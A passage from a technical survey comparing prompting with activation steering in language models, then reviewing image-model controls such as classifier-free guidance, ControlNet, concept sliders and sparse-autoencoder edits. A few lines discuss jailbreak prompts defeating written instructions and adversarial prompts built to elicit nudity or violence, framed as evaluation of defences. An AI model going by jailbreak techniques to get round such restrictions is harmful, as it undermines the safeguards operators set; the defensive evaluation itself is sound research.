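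Heyman and Vandeputte found a similar benefit for formatting instructions, such as a request for a certain number of sections. Across four models, prompting alone produced the right format 62–86% of the time. Adding PSR at one layer raised this to 83–93% but lowered coherence by up to 6 points out of 100.

Braun and colleagues scored the summaries with automatic measures, which can miss subtle invented facts. They also chose the layers by rule of thumb and tested only one way of making steering vectors, so better-tuned steering might do less damage. Even so, their results are a good reason to try a prompt first and add a little steering if the effect is too weak.

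### What steering offers

For an interactive tool, the clearest advantage of steering is that users can adjust its strength continuously, whereas the effect of rewording a prompt is hard to predict. SteerScope includes a blunt prompt to use the concept even if the answer makes no sense. On the larger model, this prompt raised the concept rating by 1.45, more than any other method in the same test, but made the answers considerably less relevant. On the smaller model, it had less effect than the standard prompt. Rewording a prompt does change the strength, but a numbered scale makes it easier to adjust in small steps and return to an earlier setting.

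Steering is also persistent, because it acts on every token and does not depend on the model still following an instruction from much earlier in the conversation. This should help in long sessions, but AxBench and SteerScope rate the target concept in answers of at most 128 tokens, which are too short to test this. There is better evidence that steering persists when users try to override it. When Wu, Yu and colleagues used RePS to suppress a concept, the suppression withstood jailbreak prompts that defeated a written instruction. This matters more to a company enforcing a restriction than to a writer, who can stop asking for the unwanted concept.

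A finished slider lets users adjust a quality without describing it, which helps when they can't put it into words. For example, an editor may be able to sort articles by whether they sound like the magazine without being able to explain the difference. A mean-difference vector can be computed from those two groups of articles without a description of the style. The editor could also put sample articles in a prompt, so it makes sense to compare the two approaches before building a slider.

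### What steering costs

The examples used for steering are cheap because a language model can write them, at less than $0.00006 each in AxBench. But steering takes more engineering work than prompting, because a developer has to repeat the calibration and the tests for side effects for each model, but can often reuse a prompt with little change.

Some methods also lose their advantage when data is scarce. With 144 labelled examples per concept, PSR at every layer improved SteerScope's overall score more than prompting did on both models. In a separate test with 24 examples, it improved the score by 0.63 and 0.91, less than prompting's 0.79 and 1.06. HyperSteer and mean-difference vectors kept more of their full effect with little data, but the mean-difference vectors had a small effect even with full data.

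Many developers can only send text to a closed model and receive text back. They cannot add a vector, so they have to use prompting. This is also why all the comparisons above use models with downloadable weights.

A closed-model provider could run the steering itself and offer customers a slider. Golden Gate Claude had only one fixed setting, though, and Goodfire's deprecated service ran open Llama models rather than closed ones. It is unconfirmed whether any major closed-model provider offers customers activation-level controls in late 2026, so a developer who needs them would need to check the provider's current documentation. The developer could instead switch to an open model, but this makes sense only if that model does the task well enough without steering.

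A product can still have sliders without this access, because a slider can change the prompt instead.

### Which to try first

| Situation | Try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A one-off request, or a property that is easy to describe | Prompt | It needs no examples or calibration |
| Factual accuracy matters more than a strong effect | Prompt | Strong steering can make the model invent facts |
| A closed model with text-only access | Prompt, or a slider that changes the prompt | The developer cannot edit activations |
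| One control for several languages | Prompt | Steering may reduce relevance more outside English |
| A small open model that responds weakly to instructions | Prompt plus moderate steering | The combination gives more control at a lower strength |
| A tone or style that users want to adjust by degrees | Steering within a tested range, with a matching prompt | A number is easier to adjust in small steps than wording |
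| A quality that people can show but not describe | Examples in a prompt, then a vector made from the same examples | The comparison shows whether a vector is worth building |
| A restriction that users may try to override | Prompt plus trained steering, tested against attacks | A jailbreak can defeat a written instruction |

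## Controlling images through prompts, layouts and trained sliders

Several controls for image models do not require interpreting the denoiser's activations. A user can change how strongly the prompt affects the image, fix the image's layout, add a small set of trained weights, or edit the vectors that represent the prompt. The most common of these controls is the "guidance" or "CFG" setting in image-generation software.

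### Classifier-free guidance

CFG stands for classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced as a way to trade variety for quality. The user supplies a prompt and a guidance scale, s. At each timestep, the software runs the denoiser once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, then combines the two noise predictions. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives the formula as

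ε̃ = ε(∅) + s · (ε(y) − ε(∅))

where ε(y) is the prediction with the prompt y and ε(∅) is the prediction without it. Suppose the denoiser predicts (0.2, 0.5) without the prompt and (0.4, 0.4) with it. The prompt has changed the prediction by (0.2, −0.1), and a guidance scale of 7.5 multiplies that change:

ε̃ = (0.2, 0.5) + 7.5 × (0.2, −0.1) = (1.7, −0.25)

At a scale of 0 the prompt has no effect, and at 1 the software uses the prompted prediction unchanged. Above 1, it moves past that prediction, further from the unprompted one. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as (1 + w) · ε(y) − w · ε(∅), so a program that follows their convention would show a scale of 7.5 as 6.5.

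One network can make both predictions because some of its training examples have their captions replaced with empty ones. In Ho and Salimans' experiments, doing this for 10% or 20% of the examples worked about equally well, while 50% gave worse pictures. The method requires two runs of the denoiser per timestep instead of one.

"Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance" measured the trade-off between clarity and variety on small pictures of labelled objects and animals. FID compares a whole set of generated pictures with a set of real ones, and lower is better. The Inception score is higher when a classifier can label the pictures confidently. FID was best, at 1.55, with a guidance scale of 1.1, and worsened to 26.22 at a scale of 5. The Inception score rose from 54 at a scale of 1 to 260 at a scale of 5. Strong guidance made each picture a clearer example of its class but made the pictures more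 alike, so a user who wants a range of ideas from one prompt can try a lower scale.

Ho and Salimans also noticed that strongly guided pictures had saturated colours. The arithmetic suggests why. The guided prediction (1.7, −0.25) is three times as long as the prompted one, and the software uses it to estimate the clean picture:

z₀ = (z − σε̃) / α

For example, a noisy picture of (0.3, 0.3) might have equal shares of picture and noise, with α and σ both 0.5. The prompted prediction then gives a clean picture of (0.2, 0.2), and the guided one gives (−1.1, 0.85). If pixel values ran from −1 to 1, −1.1 would be out of range and 0.85 would be close to the limit. Across a whole picture, values like these would produce harsh, overly intense colours.

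A negative prompt uses the same formula, but the software replaces the empty prompt with the user's description of what should not appear. This pushes the image away from that description instead of away from the model's average picture. If the negative prompt "cartoon" gives a prediction of (0.3, 0.3), the guided result becomes (0.3, 0.3) + 7.5 × (0.1, 0.1) = (1.05, 1.05).

How well negative prompts work depends heavily on the subject. *Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) reports that in Stable Diffusion 1.4, on a set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, a negative prompt cut the share of pictures with detectable nudity from 17.8% to 0.74%. On prompts that attackers designed to produce violence, it only reduced the share of violent pictures from 99.6% to 94.8%. Pictures generated from ordinary captions also matched their captions slightly less well.

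### Keeping or supplying a layout

Guidance cannot keep an image's composition fixed when the prompt changes. If a user changes "a cat on a sofa" to "a dog on a sofa", the model may also draw a different sofa in a different room, even from the same starting noise. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) was an influential attempt to prevent this in U-Net models.

The method relies on cross-attention, the layers through which the prompt's words influence the picture. Every position in the picture gives each word a weight:

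M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Here Q comes from the picture, K comes from the words, and d is the dimension of the vectors being compared. The weights for one word form a map of where that word acts. The layer uses these weights to mix a third set of vectors, V, which carry the words' content. The user supplies an original prompt and an edited one. The software generates both pictures from the same noise and copies the maps M from the first generation into the second, but takes V from the edited prompt. If the edit changes "cat" to "dog", the dog therefore appears roughly where the cat was.

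*Attention in Diffusion Model* (2025), a survey, lists three operations: swapping a word, adding a phrase while keeping the maps of the existing words, and multiplying one word's map by a number. The multiplication works like a slider that can, for instance, make "snowy" stronger or weaker. But a word's map often includes places where the word does not belong, and *A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that high weights there often degrade the picture. Editing a photograph also requires inversion, a search for starting noise that would reproduce the photograph.

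ControlNet lets the user supply a layout, whereas Prompt-to-Prompt preserves one that the model has already produced. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) describes versions trained to accept outlines, depth maps, human poses or maps that label each region. For example, the user might sketch a stick figure with one arm raised and write "chef in kitchen" to request a chef in that pose.

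ControlNet leaves the original model's weights unchanged and adds a second path for the layout. *Controllable Text-to-Image Generation with GPT-4* (2023) describes this path as a trainable copy of Stable Diffusion's 12 encoder blocks and its middle block. So-called zero convolutions, small layers whose weights all start at zero, connect the copy to the original:

output = original(x) + zero(copy(x, layout))

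At the start of training the second term is zero, so the untrained path does not change the images the model produces. The zero layers can still learn. In y = w · x, a small change in w changes y in proportion to x, which is not zero, so training can move w away from zero at the first step. Zhang and colleagues found that training was robust both with fewer than 50,000 examples and with more than a million.

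A ControlNet works best with the model it was trained with. *CCM* (2023) took one trained with a diffusion model and attached it to a consistency model, a related type that needs very few steps. The pictures still followed the broad content of the layout but often looked unrealistic.

Developers have to adapt both designs for newer architectures. FLUX.1 handles text and image through shared attention, without separate cross-attention layers, and a diffusion transformer has no encoder half to copy. Many edits no longer require these adaptations. Editors such as FLUX.1 Kontext take the existing picture as an input along with a written instruction, so the model can preserve parts of the picture without copying attention maps. A layout drawing is still useful for specifying an exact pose or arrangement, which is tedious to describe in words.

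### Training a concept slider

Prompt-to-Prompt requires a suitable pair of prompts for every picture. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, instead trained a reusable control for each attribute. For an age slider, the user supplies a target such as "person" and two opposites, "old person" and "young person". Training then repeats these steps:

1. Generate a partly denoised picture of a person.
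2. Ask the original model for its noise predictions under the target, the positive and the negative prompt.
3. Combine them into a goal, ε(target) + η · (ε(positive) − ε(negative)), where η sets how far the goal moves.
4. Adjust the slider's weights so that the model predicts this goal when its prompt is just "person".

If, for example, the model predicts (0.4, 0.4) for "person", (0.5, 0.3) for "old person" and (0.3, 0.4) for "young person", the difference between old and young is (0.2, −0.1). With η = 2, the training target is (0.4, 0.4) + 2 × (0.2, −0.1) = (0.8, 0.2). The calculation resembles guidance, but training stores the result in weights, so generating a picture requires no extra prompts.

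The stored weights have a restricted form known as LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. The software adds a matrix ΔW to a layer's original weights W₀:

W = W₀ + αΔW, with ΔW = BA

B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide. The width of B is the rank. For a layer with 3,072 inputs and outputs, a full ΔW has about 9.4 million numbers, but at rank 4, B and A together have only 24,576. The low rank keeps the file small and lets the slider change each layer in only a few directions.

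α is the slider's position. Training fixes ΔW once, and the user chooses α for each picture, with negative values making the person younger. The software usually leaves the slider off for the first timesteps, while the composition forms, and then switches it on. A later start preserves more of the picture but weakens the edit, and Gandikota and colleagues found the best balance when the slider stayed off for roughly the first 15–25% of the process. *CASL* (2026) used concept sliders for comparison, with a rank of 4 and scales from 1 to 128, but switched them on halfway through.

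Gandikota and colleagues compared their sliders with Prompt-to-Prompt and with a simpler method that adds new prompts partway through generation. They used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to measure how much closer each edit brought the picture to a description of the requested change. They used LPIPS to estimate how different the edited picture looked from the original.

| Attribute | Prompt-to-Prompt: CLIP gain / LPIPS | Added prompts: CLIP gain / LPIPS | Concept slider: CLIP gain / LPIPS |
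|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.10 / 0.15 | 3.14 / 0.13 | 3.93 / 0.06 |
| Hair | 3.45 / 0.15 | 5.14 / 0.15 | 5.59 / 0.10 |
| Sky | 0.43 / 0.15 | 1.55 / 0.14 | 1.56 / 0.13 |
| Rust | 7.67 / 0.25 | 6.67 / 0.18 | 7.60 / 0.09 |

The sliders changed the pictures less overall than the other methods did, and in nearly every case they did at least as well on the requested attribute. For the sky, the added prompts did almost as well without any training. The comparison uses only one slider strength, so it does not show how the methods compare at others.

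Low LPIPS does not rule out entanglement. A direction from "young person" to "old person" may also change race or gender, if the model's typical old person differs from its typical young one in those respects too. Gandikota and colleagues dealt with this much as CAA does, by matching the two sides. They named a race in both prompts of a pair, made such a pair for each of several races, and added up the differences:

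goal = ε(target) + η · Σₚ [ε(positive, p) − ε(negative, p)]

where p runs over the attributes to preserve. With this objective, the age slider changed race or gender in 10% of pictures, compared with 36% without it. The low rank helped too. When the researchers trained the weights without that limit, the figure was 19%, and the average difference from the original picture rose from 0.06 to 0.23. A 10% rate is still a lot for a control labelled only "age". The method also requires someone to foresee which attributes need protection.

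An artist can also define a slider with pairs of before-and-after pictures. Training fits the slider's negative setting to the "before" pictures and its positive setting to the "after" pictures. Gandikota and colleagues made an eye-size slider this way, which enlarged the average eye area 2.75 times while changing little else. They also made sliders from StyleGAN, an older kind of image generator with individual controls for features such as cheekbone structure and the distance between the eyes. To make each slider, they moved one of these controls and used the resulting faces as training pairs.

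Some sliders improved overall image quality. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged the hands distorted in 62% of 150 pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, but in only 22% after the researchers applied a "fix hands" slider. Participants also preferred the realism of pictures made with a "repair" slider in about 80% of 250 comparisons. However, FID improved when the researchers moved this slider towards distortion, so tuning it by FID alone would have made the pictures look worse.

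### Sliders from a prompt's own variation

A concept slider requires someone to choose the attribute, whereas *SliderSpace* (2025) starts with just a prompt. If a user asks a model for many pictures of a monster, the pictures will differ in ways the user might not have thought of, such as texture, body shape or drawing style. The method breaks this variation into directions and makes each one adjustable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then names the directions, as a language model also does in DimSteer.

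SliderSpace found 64 directions in under two hours on one A100 graphics card, using a version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only four steps per image. The tests used it to break down a concept, explore art styles, and restore variety to fast models, which often produce similar pictures for the same prompt. Restoring variety is difficult because if a model draws nearly the same monster every time, there is little variation to find. The paper suggests generating the pictures with the slower original model or having a language model write more varied prompts.

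SliderSpace is better for browsing than for specific requests, because its 64 directions may not include the one the user wants. The main obstacle to such requests is having to train each slider. *FreeSliders* (2025) offers sliders that need no training. It also describes an intermediate approach, Prompt Sliders, which trains one vector per concept and adds an adjustable amount of it to the prompt's representation, leaving the denoiser's weights unchanged.

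### Editing the prompt's representation

Researchers can also train an SAE on the vectors that the text encoder produces for each token, and use the SAE's features to edit the prompt in ways that are hard to put into words.

Kim and Ghadiyaram let the user name a concept in ordinary words. The software runs those words through the text encoder and then through the SAE, and adds the result to the prompt's vectors:

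x′ = x + W_dec(λ · ENC(x_C))

Here x is the prompt's representation, x_C is the concept's, ENC is the SAE's encoder, W_dec is its decoder and λ is the slider's value. A negative λ removes the concept. Once the SAE is trained, a user can control new concepts without further training.

They tested removal most thoroughly. At λ = −0.5, together with a push in the opposite direction on the empty prompt, the share of pictures with detectable nudity fell from 17.8% to 0.36%. That is only a little better than the 0.74% for a negative prompt, and the SAE had trained on the test prompts. The tests with hostile prompts are more convincing because the SAE had not trained on those. Across four sets of hostile prompts, the average share with nudity was 87% for the original model, 16% with a negative prompt and 4% with the SAE. For violence, the SAE did far better than a negative prompt but still left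 43.7% of pictures violent, down from 99.6%.

The method added 0.14 seconds to the roughly three seconds needed to generate a picture. In a study with 22 participants and 50 harmless pictures, participants chose the steered version 44.7% of the time and the original 44.9%. But FID worsened from 16.7 to 18.7, so the edit probably had some side effects that viewers did not mind. Evidence for creative uses is thinner and consists mainly of example pictures. In one, raising λ for "full shot" turned a close-up of a dog's face into a view of the whole animal.

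During steering, Kim and Ghadiyaram switched off the rule that limits the SAE to its strongest features, because the rule discarded information that mattered for picture quality and for removing the concept. Their success therefore does not prove that the SAE had isolated a single "nudity" feature.

Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *SAEdit*, aimed for more precise edits. If a prompt mentions a woman and a child, the user can make only the woman laugh. The software compares pairs of prompts such as "a woman" and "a woman laughing", and looks for the SAE features whose activity rises most from the first to the second. A language model writes many such pairs in different settings, and the software extracts the direction they have most in common. It then changes only the vector e of the chosen word:

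e′ = DEC(ENC(e) + ω · d)

where DEC is the SAE's decoder, d is the direction and ω is the slider. As with concept sliders, the edit starts gently and grows stronger in later timesteps. In the example that Kamenetsky and colleagues show, a direction from a single pair made a face only slightly angry. Using many pairs strengthened the anger but also altered the woman's hair colour and necklace, and the gradual start brought them back.

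Kamenetsky and colleagues state that ω = 0 returns the original vector, but their formula leaves out the reconstruction error, so the image could change slightly even at that setting.

The SAE works on T5, a text encoder that several image models share, so the same directions worked in both FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The edits failed for images unlike those the image model usually generates, because the denoiser still has to be able to draw what the text vectors describe. For example, adding a beard to a woman turned her into a man, and making a dog green made it look like a cartoon.

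Other results are weaker. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) steered Stable Diffusion with individual SAE features, and had a model name each feature by comparing pictures with and without it. Steering lowered the pictures' CLIP similarity to the original prompt from 0.264 to 0.216. The steered pictures had a similarity of 0.228 to a caption that added the feature's name to the prompt. This 0.012 difference between the captions was statistically clear but smaller than the drop, so the pictures lost more of what the user had asked for than the added attribute explains. The paper also does not report how well the unsteered pictures matched the longer caption, so it is unclear how much of the 0.012 came from steering.

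Olson and colleagues found Stable Diffusion 3.5 much harder to steer and attributed this to its three separate text encoders. They trained one SAE on the output of all three and steered with highly active features, many of which had no clear meaning. Kamenetsky and colleagues steered the same model successfully by editing only one of the encoders, T5, using directions built for a chosen attribute. How a direction is found may therefore matter as much as the model.

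A public playground from June 2024 let visitors edit pictures by turning up SAE features for a time of day, an emotion or the number of objects. CLIP turns a picture into a vector, and some image models, such as Kandinsky 2.2, can generate a new picture from that vector. The playground's developer trained the SAE on the vectors of 1.4 million pictures. The software added the SAE's reconstruction error back after each edit, because pictures otherwise lost some of their visual quality.

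The developer applied each feature at high strength to a standard picture to see what it did. A human reviewer found that 88% of 200 randomly chosen features produced a clear change of the expected kind, but rated only 63% of the automatic labels good or great. A later version, trained on five million pictures, grouped similar features so that visitors could adjust them together and recognise a group by sight, which helps with visual qualities that have no name. Unlike SAEdit, the tool could not easily change one person and leave the next one alone, because its vector describes the whole picture.

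### What a slider adds to an instruction

Instruction-following editors have raised the standard for sliders. A user can give FLUX.1 Kontext a photograph of a man and ask it to make him younger, without training, example pairs or inversion. The editor can also handle thousands of other requests, whereas most sliders make only one kind of edit.

As with text, the main advantage of a slider is fine control over degree. Kontext had no setting for edit strength, so as a substitute Kamenetsky and colleagues varied its guidance scale or had a language model write mild and extreme versions of each instruction. Participants compared three strengths of the same edit from SAEdit and from a competitor. The table gives the share who preferred SAEdit.

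| Competitor | Preserves the picture | Fits the request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kontext, varying guidance | 73% | 71% | 70% |
| Kontext, varying the wording | 60% | 68% | 70% |
| Concept sliders trained for FLUX | 71% | 67% | 71% |

The guidance scale worked poorly as a slider. For one set of example pictures, the team had to choose the prompt by hand and found the most plausible results at scales of 1.5 and 1.6, which leaves little room to adjust it. Rewording the prompt was a stronger competitor, especially at preserving the rest of the picture. The study collected 390 responses across four competitors, or about 100 each if evenly spread, so the 60% is only borderline evidence of a difference.

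The test also suited sliders. All the pictures showed people, and "fits the request" included how gradual the change was, which an editor without a strength setting can't directly control. The test dates from October 2025, and newer editors may respond better to words such as "slightly". The results support using a slider when the degree of change matters, but they are much weaker evidence about single edits, where a user just wants the man to look younger and would accept any reasonable result.

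Sliders made from example pictures also suit qualities that are hard to describe, such as a particular eyebrow shape. A third advantage may be that sliders make it easier to repeat an edit across pictures. An editor interprets the instruction separately for each picture, so "slightly older" could mean five years in one portrait and twenty in the next. A slider applies the same change to the weights every time, though the visible effect can vary between pictures, and moving the slider by equal steps may not change a picture by equal amounts.

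Developers can also add a slider to an image-editing model. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) trains a small set of added weights that turns the lights in a scene on or off. Training uses both a positive and a negative setting for the weights, so the sign alone determines whether the lights are on. The method is designed to work with very few examples.

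## Controlling images through the denoiser's internal features

Concept sliders change the denoiser's weights, and SAEdit changes the vectors that represent the prompt. Software can also edit the activations inside the denoiser while it makes the picture, much as CAA and feature steering do in a language model. This is attractive mainly because a user can point to the part of the picture that should change.

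### A place and a time as well as a direction

At every timestep, the denoiser computes a new grid of activations, one for each position in the picture. An image control therefore needs a place and a time as well as a direction and a strength:

h′(t, p) = h(t, p) + α · M(p) · S(t) · v

Here t is the timestep and p is the position. The mask M is 1 at the positions the user selected and 0 elsewhere, and the schedule S is 1 at the timesteps when the control is on. To change the style of a whole picture, the software would set M to 1 everywhere.

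Research on such controls began in 2022 and 2023 with the U-Net's bottleneck, the middle of the network, where the grid is smallest. *CASL* describes the 2022 method Asyrp, which learns a shift to add to the bottleneck activations. At each timestep, the sampler combines an estimate of the clean picture with a term for the remaining noise. Asyrp applies its shift only to the estimate, which changes the content without disturbing the rest of the process. However, the shifts were entangled, so moving the "smile" shift from −2 to 2 made people smile more but also changed their identity, hairstyle and gender.

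*CASL* tries to separate these attributes with an SAE trained on bottleneck activations. It uses 1,000 real pictures per concept to learn which feature matters most for the desired shift, then adjusts only that feature. Its tests use denoisers that each specialise in one kind of picture, such as faces, dogs or churches, so the results may not carry over to text-to-image models.

To score an edit, *CASL* uses classifiers for many attributes and computes an editing precision ratio (EPR):

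EPR = average change in the target attribute / average change in the other attributes

For smiling, the ratio was 4.5 for *CASL*, 3.2 for Asyrp and 0.9 for a concept slider. *CASL* also had the highest ratio on the other four facial attributes, but its lead over the best competitor was at most 0.13. With 32 pictures per attribute and standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.2, leads that small could easily be chance. EPR measures the size of a change but not its direction, so an edit that made half the people smile less would still score as a change in smiling.

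Adjusting several features at once lowered the ratio, even though 16 features together identified smiling faces with 99% accuracy, compared with 67% for the top feature alone. Detecting a property is a different task from changing it cleanly, as it is in language models.

### Painting features onto a picture

Surkov and colleagues brought SAEs to a text-to-image model, SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. Eleven blocks of its U-Net use cross-attention to take in the prompt. The researchers chose the four with the greatest effect on the picture and proceeded as follows:

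1. Generate pictures for 1.5 million captions, each in a single timestep.
2. At each chosen block, record the update, which is the block's output minus its input. Every picture gives a grid of 16 by 16 updates, or 384 million in total for each block.
3. Train one SAE per block on these updates. The best version had 5,120 features, of which at most 160 could be active at any position.
4. To use a feature, add its direction to the updates at the positions the user has painted.

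All positions share one SAE, so a feature's values across the grid map where it is active. The blocks seem to specialise. The table gives the role Surkov and colleagues propose for each block and the edits for which an automatic ranking most often chose that block's features.

| Block | Proposed role | Edits that relied on it most |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Overall composition | Few |
| mid.0 | Unclear, perhaps abstract information | Few |
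| up.0.0 | Details | Objects, content and pose |
| up.0.1 | Colour, texture and style | Colour, material, background and style |

The researchers were surprised that the composition block ranked low, because its features had strong effects when they applied them by hand. The ranking compared pairs of pictures made from the same noise and almost the same prompt. Such pictures probably have similar compositions, which would leave little for this block to change.

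A small example shows what painting does. Reduce the grid to two positions, A and B, with updates of two numbers each. The updates are (2, 0) at A and (1, 1) at B. The user paints A with a feature whose direction is (0.6, 0.8), at strength 5:

A: (2, 0) + 5 × 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4)

B: (1, 1) + 5 × 0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1, 1)

So far only A has changed, by (3, 4). But suppose attention in the next block adds a tenth of A's activation to B. B then receives an extra (0.3, 0.4), although the user didn't paint B. The mask limits where the software adds the feature, but the effects can spread beyond it. The brush is also coarse, because in a picture 512 pixels wide, each of the 16 by 16 positions covers a square 32 pixels across.

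Standard SDXL needs another adjustment because it uses classifier-free guidance, which combines a prediction made with the prompt and one made without it. Suppose the feature shifts both predictions by the same amount, δ. At a guidance scale of s, the combined prediction changes by

δ + s · (δ − δ) = δ

so guidance amplifies the prompt but not the feature. Surkov and colleagues found that features added to both passes inhibit each other. They therefore add the feature in the pass with the prompt and subtract it in the pass without. If the subtraction shifts its prediction by −δ, the combined change is (2s − 1)δ, or 14δ at a scale of 7.5. A developer who moves a feature slider from one model to another has to check how the software handles the two passes, because the same number could have a very different effect.

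Surkov and colleagues trained the SAEs only on one-step generation, but the features also worked in four-step SDXL Turbo and in standard SDXL without further training. The project page, *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, shows a similar transfer between two versions of FLUX. Such transfer saves developers from training new SAEs for every related model.

The page links to a demonstration with more than 20,000 features, and an animation shows a brush painting some of them onto a picture. To preview a feature, the software generates a picture from an empty prompt with every other feature turned off. The preview shows what the feature produces, which may differ from the pictures that activate it. Previews of features from the composition block show recognisable scenes, and those from the style block show textures.

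For a more systematic test, Surkov and colleagues built RIEBench, a benchmark of 296 pairs of prompts in nine categories. One pair asks for a cute little pig and a cute little bunny, both with big eyes, and the model draws both from the same noise. Software outlines the two animals and finds the features that are more active in the pig. It then adds those features and removes some of the bunny's while the model redraws the bunny.

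For a given amount of change in the picture, SAE features brought the result closer to the new prompt than individual neurons or whole activations did, in every category except deleting objects. A common failure in deletion was that the object moved elsewhere. Transferring whole activations was also highly effective, and the SAE results approached that level as the researchers transferred more features, so the advantage of SAE features seems to be finer control over how much to transfer. Surkov and colleagues kept only pairs in which they could see the relevant difference and the outlines were correct, so ordinary use would be harder.

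### When composition and style settle

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, studied how the available edits change during denoising. They trained separate SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for the start, middle and end of the process. To label the features, they used vision models to outline the objects in finished pictures. If a feature was active mainly where apples appeared, they added "apple" to its labels.

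With these labels, Tinaz and colleagues could use the features active in the first timestep to predict roughly where each object would be in the finished picture. At that point, the denoiser's estimate of the picture still showed nothing recognisable.

They then tried to move objects. For the prompt "An apple in a basket", the software set the apple features to a high value in the bottom-right quarter of the grid and to zero everywhere else, and the apples appeared only in that quarter. If the features weren't set to zero elsewhere, the model might draw another apple there, because the prompt still mentions one.

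The results depended on the timing:

- Early in denoising, edits can change the composition.
- In the middle, the composition is fixed, but edits can still change the style without moving the objects.
- At the end, only minor details of texture can change.

A control for position therefore has to act from the start, while a style control can start after the layout is settled. *Unboxing SDXL Turbo* lets visitors try this in standard SDXL with a slider that sets whether the edit starts at step 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 of 25.

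A one-step model has no middle timestep at which to intervene. Surkov and colleagues suggest that SDXL Turbo goes through a similar sequence within a single pass, from composition in earlier blocks to colour and style in later ones. A developer would therefore choose which block to intervene on instead of which timestep.

The three stages are approximate, since Tinaz and colleagues trained SAEs on only one U-Net, at three moments in the denoising process. A developer would still have to test a few starting points for each control.

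### Features in diffusion transformers

In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) encountered a new problem when they trained SAEs on FLUX.1 Schnell, a diffusion transformer that can generate an image in one step. With standard training, more than 99% of the features were dead, meaning they were almost never active. Most of the variation in FLUX's activations lies along a few dozen directions, so an SAE could score well on reconstruction by capturing those directions and leave the rest of its features unused.

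The researchers whitened the activations before training, rescaling them so that all their principal components varied equally. This reduced the share of dead features to below 30%.

They also tried a quicker method, inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA), which fills the dictionary with activations taken directly from the data. In an automatic test of whether a model could describe when an entry was active, ITDA and SAEs did about equally well, and both did better than individual neurons. Judged by eye, the ITDA entries mostly concerned colours, textures and regions, while the SAE features more often concerned objects such as hats and faces. The test scores did not reflect this difference, but it would matter to someone who wants a brush for adding a hat.

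Steering FLUX worked only when the prompt suited the feature. An anime-style feature changed the picture for "A cartoon" but not for a prompt like "A person". Shabalin and colleagues think features in later layers have little effect unless they fit what earlier layers have represented. Surkov and colleagues similarly observed that the details block of SDXL Turbo works well where the context is relevant. A slider in an interface might therefore do nothing for some prompts, and the user would have no obvious way to know why.

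Timing also mattered in FLUX. In the published examples, the software steered only the first five of seven steps, because steering all seven produced visible flaws. Turning features down sometimes worked, but it removed only small details and required much more complex prompts.

TIDE (2026) makes the SAE depend on the timestep, so one dictionary can follow how activations change during denoising. According to *CASL*, this separates the features better and makes them useful for classification, but the features still mix timing with several visual properties and give limited control over meaning. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that TIDE has also been used for safe editing and style transfer.

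D-Scope is designed to help users find the right feature among 18,432. A language model could label them all, but Xu and colleagues search by picture instead. For each feature, the software collects the 64 image patches that activate it most, each from a different picture. SigLIP 2, a model that represents pictures and text in the same space, turns each patch into a vector. The software then averages the vectors, giving more weight to patches that activate the feature more strongly.

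The user then types a request such as "red dress", and the software looks for the feature whose average is closest to the vector for those words. This direct search can return a feature for dresses in general. A contrastive search subtracts the object before comparing:

r = t("red dress") − t("dress")

where t turns words into a vector. What remains should mostly concern the colour. A segmentation model outlines the dress, and the software adds the chosen feature's direction inside the outline at every timestep. It sets the strength relative to the typical size of the activations at that timestep, much as Raj's relative dose does for text.

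The benchmark has 1,000 cases, made up of 100 target changes in 10 contexts each. For comparison, Xu and colleagues steered with the whole difference in activations between the original picture and one made from a prompt that included the change. This reference method needs the second picture, but D-Scope does not. In three models, the best dictionaries achieved 86%, 78% and 86% of the reference's gain with a single feature. Contrastive search raised the average gain by 40% or more in the two SANA models, but by only 11% in Nitro-1-PixArt.

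These percentages are probably higher than a user would get. Xu and colleagues tried several strengths for every case and reported the one with the largest gain. They also used SigLIP 2 both to choose the feature and to score the result, which favors features that produce what SigLIP 2 scores highly as a red dress over features that produce what a person would call one.

The edits also change the picture outside the selected area. In SANA-Sprint, masked feature edits using the dictionary with the largest gain produced an LPIPS difference of 0.166 there, somewhat more than the reference's 0.147 but much less than the 0.393 for a new picture made from the edited prompt. In one example, doubling the strength did not improve the dress and nearly doubled the change elsewhere. This is a good reason for an interface to show the whole picture after each adjustment, even when the user is working on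 a small part of it.

The study also compared 150 SAEs and found that accurate reconstruction is a poor guide to the number of usable controls. One SAE explained 99.97% of the variance in the activations while using only 1.5% of its features. A developer choosing an SAE should check how many features are active often enough to inspect.

### Steering with questions and answers

A dictionary search can succeed only if the dictionary contains a suitable feature. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) instead trained a language model to use the denoiser's activations to answer questions about an unfinished picture. They call it a Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle (DAO).

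The denoiser is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which represents each picture in these tests as 1,024 patches. A small network condenses their activations into 64 vectors and inserts them into the input of Llama 3.1 8B, just before the question. Training used about 2.5 million questions and answers on 500,000 generated pictures. Some were about details that the prompt didn't specify. For the prompt "capital letter a", for example, the question was what colour the letter is, and the answer was dark green.

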